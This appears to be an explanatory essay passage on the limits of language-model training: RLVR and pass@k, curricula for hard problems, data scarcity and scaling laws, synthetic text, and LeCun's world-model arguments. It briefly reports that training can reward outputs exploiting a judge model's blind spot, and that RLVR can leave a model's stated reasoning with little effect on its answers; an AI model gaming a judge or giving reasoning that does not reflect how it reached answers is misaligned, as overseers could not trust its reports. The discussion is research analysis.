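AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@*k* overstates base models' reasoning ability in a similar way, because the models often reach a right answer through faulty or incomplete reasoning.

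They therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. An 8-billion-weight model judged the reasoning, and manual checks confirmed that it was reliable. By this measure, a 32-billion-weight model trained with RLVR did better than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also cite other experiments in which RLVR raised ordinary pass@*k*, most clearly on recent programming problems, where guessing is hard.

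Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection. They read the successful attempts at the hardest problems the models could solve, and found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K. They also removed the 12 of 30 AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the base model still caught up on the remaining 18. Lucky answers therefore probably don't explain all of their result, but they may explain part of it, because these checks cover few problems and mostly small models.

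Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though the program checks only the answer. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts contain correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. In a large group, the average advantage is 1.46 for attempts with correct reasoning and −0.36 for the others, so training makes correct reasoning more common. The theorem requires some of the model's attempts to contain correct reasoning before training starts, so it is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that RLVR selects among things the model can already do.

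It also needs the answer to depend on the reasoning, which it doesn't always do. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight model with RLVR on 40 puzzle tasks. They cut its chain of thought short at each token to see how much the rest affected the answer. RLVR improved accuracy, but the importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended close to zero. On the tasks where the reasoning mattered least, a model trained to answer directly did about as well.

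A little training on good examples of reasoning before RLVR largely fixed this, and so did an extra reward for reasoning that affects the answer. The problem also seems smaller on hard mathematics, where He and colleagues found that erasing the chain of thought greatly lowered accuracy.

### Starting with problems the model can solve

If a model never solves the hard problems, developers can include easier ones in its training. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proved that including easier problems can determine whether a model learns to reason at all. In the paper's task, the model sees the links of two chains in scrambled order, then a starting point on one of them, and has to find the end of that chain. It can write down any number of points along the way. The reward depends only on which of the two ends it reaches. Before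 training, the model tends slightly to step forward along the chain, but it also steps backwards and jumps to the other chain.

They analysed a simplified one-layer transformer on chains of *n* points. If a share *c* of the training problems start within a few steps of the end and the rest start far away, training time of order *n*²/(*c*ε²) is enough for the model to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε from any starting point. If every problem starts far from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after a training time that grows exponentially with *n*.

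Even a random walk earns the reward about half the time. A slightly better tendency to step forward makes almost no difference to that rate, much as a nearly correct guess made almost no difference in the hidden parity problem. If the model has a 10% chance of jumping to the other chain at each step, it completes 50 steps without a jump only 0.5% of the time, and after a jump it is about equally likely to finish at either end. When the model starts one step from the end, the same improvement raises the reward immediately, and a model that has learned to step forward there can do it anywhere.

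Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained to solve systems of simple equations. Trained only on problems of difficulty 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems of that difficulty and then stopped improving. With an equal mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15, it reached 96.2%. With a mixture that went only up to difficulty 10, it still solved 91.6% of problems of difficulty 15. The model had learned to solve harder problems than any it had trained on, using only rewards for right answers. Training on very easy problems alone did not work.

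The method depends on the easy and hard cases having the same solution. Following a chain for 50 steps means repeating one operation, so practice on short chains teaches everything the long ones require. Easy problems would help less if the hard ones needed an idea that never came up in the easy ones.

When there are no easier problems to train on, worked solutions can be used to make them. Amani and colleagues show the model the first part of a solution and reward it for finishing correctly. With 39 of the 40 steps in the earlier example filled in, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds on half its attempts instead of once in 10^12. As the model improves, the program shows it less of the solution. The program sets the amount separately for each problem, reducing it when the model's average reward is above a threshold and increasing it when the average is below.

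One test of the method used a task made of 16 linked parity calculations, in which a random answer has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being valid. A Llama model with about a billion weights learned the task in fewer than 700 training steps. After imitation followed by ordinary RLVR, the same model had learned only the format of the answers. On pairs of GSM8K problems joined into one long problem, a 3-billion-weight base model solved 0% after ordinary RLVR and 49.2% after training that revealed partial solutions. Pass@*k* also improved, especially at large *k*. The method brought no gain when a model could already solve nearly all of its training problems.

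Cai and colleagues (June 2026) used a teacher model for the same purpose. In each of three rounds, their model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and they sort the problems by how many attempts it needs to succeed. The teacher then writes solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model solves only occasionally and ten that are slightly too hard for it. The model briefly trains to imitate these solutions, then continues with ordinary RLVR on a mix that includes enough solvable problems to produce rewards.

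They tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights and tested them on two years of AIME and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The new training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

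Some of the gain may come from how the tests were run. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already learned to reason at length, but before this training it solved only 15% of MATH500 on its first attempt, against 50% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A length limit or a required answer format may have held it back, and the training may partly have taught it to cope with that. For another model, Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR beat the curriculum on two of the three tests. The curriculum also combined a teacher with rewards, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

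These experiments make it unlikely that the base model's abilities set a fixed limit on what it can learn from rewards, but two of the three methods rely on someone who can already solve the problems. Nobody can reveal part of the solution to an open research problem, so a model would need easier questions that lead towards it, each with an answer the model can check. Mathematics has many such questions, including special cases and intermediate results, and models have since found new proofs.

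### Tasks without an automatic checker

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as "fundamentally constrained to verifiable tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming". No program can reliably check whether a legal strategy was wise or a manager handled a complaint well. Developers can still produce a reward for such work, but each method has a drawback.

People can judge the results, but they are slow and may prefer an answer that sounds right to one that is right. Another model can judge much faster, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but if it has a blind spot, training will reward whatever exploits it. *Escaping the Verifier* proposes learning to reason from demonstrations, which needs no checker but makes the model depend on examples again. The remaining option is to wait for the real outcome. Patel's example is a start-up, which may produce one clear reward in ten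 years.

Even checkable tasks require human work. Patel, setting out the strongest version of Sutton's case, calls RLVR environments "human furnished playgrounds" because people choose the skills and build the tests. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder, makes a similar complaint about artificial training data in the Sequoia Capital interview. He says that to train a drone to navigate by echolocation, a company would first have to find experts who know what realistic data look like. A drone that learned from its own flights would not need them. Sutton adds that any simulation leaves out most of the world, including what other people are thinking.

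A language model could write many of these tests itself, so people would not have to write them all. But somebody still has to confirm that each test measures the right thing. This is easy for a test of a sorting program, but for a test of medical advice it may be as hard as judging the advice itself.

Developers would need fewer checkers if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other work. A model that learns to notice its mistakes in mathematics might also notice them in a business plan. Sutton doubts that skills carry over this way. He told Patel that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere", and that gradient descent finds some solution to the training problems without favouring one that works well elsewhere. When Patel pointed to coding agents, which had been getting better at writing well-designed programs as well as correct ones, Sutton answered that people adjust the systems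 until they generalise. He also thinks LLMs have seen too much text for anyone to know what they had to work out for themselves.

Ran-Milo and colleagues' model went from solving equations of difficulty 10 to solving equations of difficulty 15 without further training, and gradient descent had found a method that worked on both. This shows transfer within one kind of problem, but not from one kind to another. Cai and colleagues also trained and tested on mathematics, as did Yue and colleagues in their longest runs. A better experiment would train one copy of a model with RLVR on mathematics and programming, leave another copy unchanged, and have experts compare their work on something like negotiation or management without knowing which copy produced it.

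GPT-6 Astra's scores suggest that carry-over is limited, since it did far better on very difficult mathematics than on ordinary office work. The comparison is rough, because office work may also demand skills that have little to do with reasoning, such as keeping track of many files and unwritten rules. If carry-over is weak, developers will have to find a separate source of rewards for each kind of work, and for some kinds they may have to rely on slow feedback from the world, as Sutton recommends.

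## Will a shortage of text cap what models learn?

Good rewards are hard to find for work outside mathematics and programming, so a model has to learn most of what it knows about that work from text. If some abilities require more text than people have written, models may be unable to learn them, however large the networks become.

### An error that more weights cannot remove

Researchers predict how good a base model will be with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the results of many training runs. The best known comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who used it to design a model named Chinchilla. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, give it in this form:

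*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Merrill and colleagues used the same type of formula to compare architectures. *L* is the average error, −log *p*, per token of new text, *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants.

*E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can be sure which word comes after "She ordered the". *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra error from having too few weights, and *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra error from having read too little. If the stock of text is fixed and the network grows without limit, *A*/*N*^*a* shrinks toward zero and *L* falls toward *E* + *B*/*D*^*b*, but never below it. The fit by Merrill and colleagues shows roughly how much error remains.

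With their constants for an ordinary transformer, *B* = 94.9 and *b* = 0.22, this remainder is roughly 0.10 for 30 trillion tokens and 0.06 for 300 trillion. A remainder of 0.10 means that the model typically gives the right token about 90% of the probability that a perfect predictor would. Halving the remainder takes about 23 times as much text. These figures are extrapolated far beyond the small models used to fit the formula.

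A model can predict specialised text much worse than it should with little effect on its average error. Suppose that one token in a thousand comes from a specialised field, and that the model's error on those tokens is 5 higher than it need be, so that it gives the right token less than a hundredth of the probability it should. This adds only 0.005 to *L*. The formula also covers only text prediction, so it sets no limit on what a model learns from rewards.

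The formula assumes that every token is new. Xu and colleagues trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion weights on small collections of text, repeating each collection many times, and found that the formula fit the results badly. According to the formula, a given shortage of text adds the same error to a small model as to a large one. In their experiments, the shortage added more error to larger models, presumably because small models could not have made much use of the extra text.

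### How much text is there?

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that developers would be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. Two years earlier, it had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It revised that forecast for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be at least as useful as books and papers, which made the stock about five times larger. Models can also train on the same text more than once, which Epoch AI counted as another increase of two to five times. The 300 trillion tokens therefore correspond to perhaps 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text.

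The training sets that developers have described are about a tenth of the stock of text that Epoch AI estimated. In June 2025, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Llama 4 on 30 trillion and Alibaba's Qwen models on up to 35 trillion. DeepSeek has since trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion. The smaller models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report from a university in Abu Dhabi, were trained on 22 trillion. Published training sets have therefore hardly grown since mid-2025.

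OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* recounts Elon Musk's claim that AI companies have exhausted all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's talk of "peak data". The most detailed evidence against this comes from Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a model trained on 30 trillion human-written tokens. On average, the model saw each token of general web text 0.55 times and each token from PDFs 0.53 times, so Microsoft had plenty of text and left a good part of both collections unused. The model saw the computer code slightly more than twice. Microsoft was short of high-quality mathematics, and the model went through about 300 billion tokens of it 5.28 times.

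It is unknown whether the strongest models have used up more of the stock. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited 41 releases of open models. In 27 of these, the developer had published the weights but little of the material behind them. In 23 of those 27, the developer stated the size of the training set clearly enough to meet the audit's standard, but no developer gave a breakdown by subject that met it. The audit did not cover closed models such as GPT-6 and Claude, whose developers generally publish less.

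### Learning more from the same text

Training on the same text again helps less each time. A 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that about four passes are nearly as good as new text, that worthwhile gains continue to about 16 passes, and that they end at about 40. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, build on that study's formula, in which *r* passes over *D* tokens are worth

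*D* × [1 + *c*(1 − e^(−(*r* − 1)/*c*))]

tokens of new text. The constant *c* determines how quickly the value of repetition fades. If it is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and 40 passes are worth 14.9 times, while no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

Training on the same text too many times makes a model overfit, meaning that it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Sedova and colleagues found that this happens much later when only part of the text repeats. In more than 2,000 training runs, they mixed a small amount of text in a language such as German with plentiful English. The models could use the German 15 to 20 times because the fresh English kept them from simply memorising it. Training on a wider selection of text also worked better than repeating only the best. After 30 billion training tokens, models trained on the top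 tenth of a web collection had an error of 2.33 on high-quality text, compared with 2.80 for models trained on only the top hundredth.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline was to repeat the text and use larger models until overfitting set in, which left an error of 3.75.

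They then raised the weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes memorising harder. For their largest models, the best value was about 30 times the usual one. With this stronger weight decay, larger models kept improving. They also trained several copies of a model that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the text, and averaged the copies' predictions. Each copy probably learns somewhat different patterns. The table shows how many times more text the baseline would need to do equally well.

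| Recipe | Best models they trained | Estimated limit for unlimited size and number |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition and strong weight decay | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| The same, with several copies averaged | 3.75 | 5.17 |

The often-quoted figure of 5.17 is therefore an extrapolation, and they achieved 3.75. They repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a similar advantage, but DeepSeek used about 20,000 times as much text. Results from small trials may not hold at larger scales, as Microsoft found when it compared two mixtures of training text on large models, one rich in science and one about half code. Small trials had favoured the science mixture for predicting scientific text. It also led at first in the full runs, but the code mixture overtook it about halfway through 20 trillion tokens. Microsoft suspects that two of the science sources were too repetitive to be much use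 to a large model.

The recipe also takes a lot of compute. The best result came from five models of 1.4 billion weights each, which together have 35 weights for every token of text. At that ratio, 30 trillion tokens would call for about 10^15 weights, nearly 3,000 times as many as the largest K2-Horizon model has. Kim and colleagues compressed eight averaged models into one and kept 83% of the gain from averaging, but this still requires training all eight first. Even if the full factor of 5.17 held for 30 trillion tokens, it would reduce the remainder in the scaling law by only about 30%.

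In a test closer to current practice, they continued training a Llama model with three billion weights on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight copies averaged together scored 40.6% across three mathematics tests, slightly more than the 39.2% of a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens in the collection. Some of the gain came from better tuning, because the single model used the original training settings, and switching to smaller batches had already raised the 4-billion-token score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

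Other groups have since added smaller improvements. Xu and colleagues hid random tokens in the input during training so that the model could not rely on memorised details. When combined with strong weight decay, this gave a further gain equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares several such ways of varying the text between passes.

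### Text written by models

Language models can write as much text as anyone will pay for, but training on it can make them worse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier ones and found that rare material disappeared and the output became more uniform, which they named model collapse. The AI Downside's blog post *Model Collapse* (2026) connects this with a Pew Research Center finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship.

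Chance alone can make rare things disappear. Suppose an expression occurs in one sentence in a thousand, and each new model learns from a thousand sentences written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that the first thousand sentences don't include the expression. If they don't, the next model never learns it and no later model can bring it back.

The outcome depends on whether the generated text replaces the human text or joins it. Suppose that each generation estimates some average from *n* samples, and that σ² is the variance of one sample. If each generation sees only samples produced from the previous estimate, the errors pile up, and after *k* generations the variance of the estimate is *k*σ²/*n*. If the new samples are added to all the earlier ones, the second generation's error counts for only half, the third's for a third, and so on. The variance is then

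(σ²/*n*)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²),

which never exceeds 1.65σ²/*n*. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this reply to the collapse result in 2024, with theory and with experiments on language models. A developer who keeps the human text in the mix can therefore avoid the worst of the problem.

Training on generated text can even help. In a 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues used a model with 300 million weights to generate new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on that text together with the original 200 million tokens. The new model's error was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. Since the first model was trained only on those 200 million tokens, it could not have supplied new facts, so the gain must have come from making better use of the old ones.

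Rephrasing is harder to interpret. In Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, the same group had a Llama 3.1 model rewrite each web document up to 32 times. Adding the rewrites was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text. Splitting up each document and inserting explanations of how one part leads to the next was equivalent to having 1.80 times as much. But the Llama model had learned from trillions of tokens, so some of what it wrote may have come from that training rather than from the documents. The group gives evidence that this doesn't fully explain the gains, though it did not train a rewriter from scratch on the 200 million tokens, which would have been far too few.

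Developers already train models on generated text at a very large scale. Models generated about 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's training text. A contractor generated over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's largest model, mostly by rephrasing web pages, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). These models work well, so a large share of generated text does not by itself cause collapse. But they are weak evidence about many generations of models learning from each other, because developers select the text carefully and still include a lot of human writing. Generated text is also not necessary at this scale. Microsoft left generated text out of the first stage of training and tried to remove it from the web pages it collected, and its model still scored 97% on the 2025 AIME competition.

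Generated text can teach a model something new when there is an independent check on it, as in RLVR. If a proof checker throws out all of a model's wrong proofs, the model can train on a set of correct ones that it could not have assembled without the checker. The checker adds little information in the strict sense, since the rules of logic fit on a few pages. But the consequences of those rules take a lot of work to find, so a model with limited computation learns something from being shown them. AlphaZero similarly learned Go from rules that take a minute to explain. No such program can determine whether a new drug works, because that information has to come from patients in a trial.

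### Children learn from far fewer words

*AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, compares language models with the writer's own children. A child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have heard about 105 million words by age four. The essay calls this figure ludicrously high and estimates the true one is at least ten times smaller. At 0.8 words to a token, Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens are still about 230,000 times those 105 million words, and a child hearing words at the same rate would need over 900,000 years to hear them all.

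The essay concludes that a system that learns so inefficiently cannot have general intelligence, because the ability to learn is an important part of intelligence. It also addresses the objection that evolution trained the brain in advance. The human genome holds only about 700 megabytes, too little to store much knowledge of language, so children more likely inherit a better way of learning.

Children and language models do not learn the same things. A four-year-old cannot write software or summarise a contract in Portuguese, and nobody has shown how much text a model would need to learn only what a four-year-old knows. Children also learn from what they see and do, which LeCun considers the more important source. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. The 200 million tokens in Kim and colleagues' experiments are about 160 million words, more than the essay's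 high estimate for a four-year-old. Their best extrapolated error was 3.17, and they estimate that a perfect predictor's would be about 1.9. The models had clearly not mastered the text they were trained on, though it came from the web and is much harder to predict than what parents say to toddlers.

Children's efficiency shows that some method of learning can do far better than current training. It does not show that the method must be very different from a language model, although the essay assumes this when it calls the approach "fundamentally incompatible" with learning from millions of tokens. Kim and colleagues got nearly four times as much out of the same text without changing the architecture or the task of predicting the next token. That gain is still far short of 230,000-fold, and nobody knows how to close the rest of the gap.

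When people have written about a subject at length, inefficient training makes a model more expensive but doesn't limit what it can learn. A company pays to train a model on 30 trillion tokens once, and every copy then has what it learned. The essay's argument is stronger for new tasks, because an AGI must be able to learn those too. But a model that was trained inefficiently may still learn efficiently afterward. Evolution, for example, took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain that can pick up a word after hearing it once or twice.

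### Where text is scarce

Inefficient learning can limit what a model learns about subjects with little text. If a field had its own scaling law with *b* = 0.22 and a hundredth as much text as another, its remainder would be almost three times as large. In practice, fields are not so separate, since a model that has learned to reason from English text can use much of that ability in another language.

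The shortage is clearest in individual languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the web, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national data sets by 2028. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers generated 4.5 trillion tokens to make up for a shortage of good Korean text. Generated text reached 64% of the mixture in later phases of training. In *From Data to Device* (2026), a model rewrote poor German web pages as textbook passages and blog posts. Models trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on pages that were better to begin with. All three languages have many speakers and at least some good text, but there is much less to repeat or rephrase in a language with a few thousand speakers and no books.

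More text is available to developers who can pay for it or get permission to use it. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026) reports that AI companies have been buying old books in orders of up to a million. Private messages and company records would add much more, but Epoch AI thought developers were unlikely to use this data on a large scale, because of legal obstacles and because competing companies hold it.

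Much skilled work leaves almost no text. A nurse may notice that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests, and an experienced manager may know which deadlines are real, but they usually do not write down how they can tell. Repeating or rephrasing existing text cannot supply this knowledge. A model would have to learn it from recordings of the work, from rewards for doing the work well, or on the job.

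## Can predicting tokens teach a model how the physical world works?

People seldom write that pulling a tablecloth moves the plates on it, because every reader already knows. Yann LeCun thinks most human knowledge is like this, so a model that learns from text misses it. Today's AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", he said in a lecture covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October that nobody has built a robot that can do tasks without training, or a car that can drive itself everywhere, while any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

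LeCun says LLMs lack a world model, which would let them predict the results of different plans before acting on one. Gamble quotes him in *AI for the Real World* as saying that LLMs are "completely incapable of doing this". LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning is mostly manipulating symbols.

The claim is wrong if taken literally, because a current model can predict what happens to a glass that slides off a table onto a tiled floor. A more defensible version is that a model's predictions become unreliable in situations that people have not described.

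### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun told Gamble, "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text." He supports his view with a calculation, which IT之家 reported again in November 2026. A typical LLM learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text, which is 60 to 90 terabytes at three bytes per token. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends data to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second, so the two eyes together send 2 megabytes a second. Over 16,000 hours, that comes to about 115 terabytes, so the child has received at least as much data through vision alone as the largest models get from text.

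But the number of bytes in a signal is a poor measure of how much anyone can learn from it. Uncompressed high-definition video is about 190 megabytes a second, and streaming services send it at less than 1 megabyte a second with little visible loss. The best programs compress text only about tenfold. The retina already does some compression, since it has around a hundred light-sensitive cells for every fibre in the optic nerve, but a child who spends an hour in a familiar room still sees much the same thing from one second to the next. Dina reports that LeCun grants that video is repetitive but says it is dense with information about how the world works.

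People who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data, yet they reason as well as sighted people. LeCun responds in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that blind children have touch. That is a reasonable answer if the important thing is handling objects and noticing the results, but it would mean that the 115 terabytes were not important.

Video models also give us reason not to put much weight on the total amount of data. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group built while he was there, trained on more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet V-JEPA 2 does not understand the world as well as the child does. The child may have a better way of learning, or may learn more from its own actions than from watching. Either way, adding video to a model's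 training would not be enough by itself.

### Predicting a summary instead of every detail

LeCun also argues that token prediction suits language and little else. An LLM can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary because there are only about 100,000. It could not do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Even a 64 × 64 greyscale image with 256 shades per pixel has about 10^9,864 possible versions. In a debate reported by The Decoder, LeCun called the possible futures "basically an infinite list".

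A model can handle the number of possible pictures by predicting one piece at a time, just as it writes a long text one token at a time. LeCun's better argument is about what such training rewards. If someone balances a pen upright on their hand and lets go, we can predict that it will fall but not in which direction. A network trained to produce a single picture with the smallest squared difference from the real one does best by averaging all the possible falls into a blur. A network that produces probabilities avoids the blur but still has to model every reflection and shadow. LeCun told Gamble that he spent about ten years failing to learn world models by predicting pixels.

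Text is unpredictable too, and LLMs learn from it anyway, so this is a difference of degree. LeCun goes too far when he says that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world" (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a realistic scene that a user can move around in for a few minutes. But according to Transformer, the start-up World Labs says that such systems, including its own, show "what a viewer would see, not what is".

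LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each video frame into a short list of numbers that summarises it. Another, the predictor, takes the summary *z* of the current frame and an action *a* and predicts the summary of the next frame. Training reduces the error

‖predictor(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *z*ₜ₊₁‖².

Because the encoder trains at the same time, it can lower the error by leaving out whatever nobody could predict, such as the direction in which the pen falls. But it can also lower the error by giving every frame the same summary, which makes every prediction perfect and the summaries useless. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA has gone into preventing it.

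*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, prevents collapse by adding a second term to the error. This term is large unless the summaries spread out in a bell-shaped cloud. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and tries out many random sequences of actions in the predictor. It keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, generates similar ones and repeats the process. With only 15 million weights, it planned up to 48 times faster than a system based on a large pretrained vision model, and did about as well on simple simulated tasks such as pushing a block into position.

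Both the encoder and the predictor in *LeWorldModel* are transformers. So LeCun disagrees with the LLM companies mainly about what a network should predict and from what data, and the universality theorems apply to his networks about as much as to theirs. The two approaches can also work together. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) connected its encoder to a language model, which then answered questions about videos.

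Results with real robots are promising but narrow. After training on internet video, V-JEPA 2 needed fewer than 62 hours of robot video to control robot arms in places it had no data from, without rewards or task-specific training. It could pick up and move objects if someone supplied intermediate goals. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes for a system that generates pixels, according to the review *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of such planners "promising yet still limited".

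Longer plans probably require several levels of detail. A person planning a trip to Paris, for example, doesn't plan each muscle movement. *H-JEPA* (2026) begins to address this by stacking world models that predict over increasingly long periods. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, still had no product in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). LeCun said at Brown that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. JEPA is a plausible research programme, but so far it offers no evidence that LLMs cannot reach that level.

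### Do mistakes multiply?

In lectures from 2023, LeCun gave a mathematical reason why LLMs were bound to fail. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

With *e* = 0.001 and *n* = 10,000, this is about 0.00005, or one answer in 20,000. For a million tokens, it is less than 10^−400.

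The formula assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a model gets a tenth of its tokens wrong in 1% of its answers and makes no mistakes in the rest. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but 99% of its answers are correct. Real models behave somewhat like this, because some problems are much harder for them than others.

It also assumes that the model never corrects an error. If the model notices and repairs 99% of its mistakes, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about 90% of the time. Failed tests make it much easier for a coding agent to notice its mistakes. The error rate *e* can also be far lower than 0.001. The small transformer that solved 92 of the 100 hardest Sudokus, each of which took more than a million tokens, must have had a rate of fatal errors below one in ten million.

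The agents of 2026 work for hours or days and write far more than 10,000 tokens, which would be practically impossible if LeCun's assumptions held and the error rate were anywhere near 0.001. GPT-6 Astra's results do not fit a constant error rate either. If the number of steps grows in proportion to a task's length and every step is equally likely to fail, a model that succeeds at 80% of 70-minute tasks should succeed at only 50% of tasks that take about three and a half hours. Astra did not fall to 50% until tasks took 12 hours. Longer tasks are still harder for it, but its success rate falls more slowly than the formula predicts.

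LeCun's own approach has the same problem. Maes and colleagues note that errors accumulate and can spoil the plan when their predictor works from its own earlier predictions. To limit this, their system carries out only the first few actions, observes the result and plans again. An LLM agent does much the same when it runs a command and reads the output. The argument still has some force when no such feedback is available or a mistake cannot be undone. LeCun made the second point at Brown, where he said it might be dangerous to let a system act if it cannot predict the consequences.

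### A board game learned from lists of moves

LeCun told Gamble that LLMs cannot reason by searching through possible futures because they have no model of the world. Researchers have tested whether next-token prediction produces such a model by training transformers on small worlds with fully known rules.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello, a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Placing a disc flips all the opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another of the player's own discs, so the colour of a square can depend on many earlier moves. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, such as "D3, C5", with no board or rules.

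The model's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out from the transformer's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. Its error rate was 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for a probe on an untrained transformer. They also altered the internal numbers so that the probe's output for one square changed to the other colour. The transformer's predictions changed to match the altered board, so it was using this information to predict moves.

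The first probes had to be nonlinear, so they might have computed part of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe is enough if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. These experiments refute the claim that predicting tokens can never produce a model of the world the tokens describe. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and 20 million random games cover it far more evenly than text covers the physical world.

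### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A later experiment seemed to show the opposite. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. One training set contained only shortest routes, another shortest routes with some variation, and a third random walks. Given new pairs of starts and destinations, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time.

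Making legal moves can be a poor test of understanding, as Vafa and colleagues show with an imaginary game. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore checked whether a model accepts the same continuations after two different routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. A perfect model would score 1. The model trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the others did far worse. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

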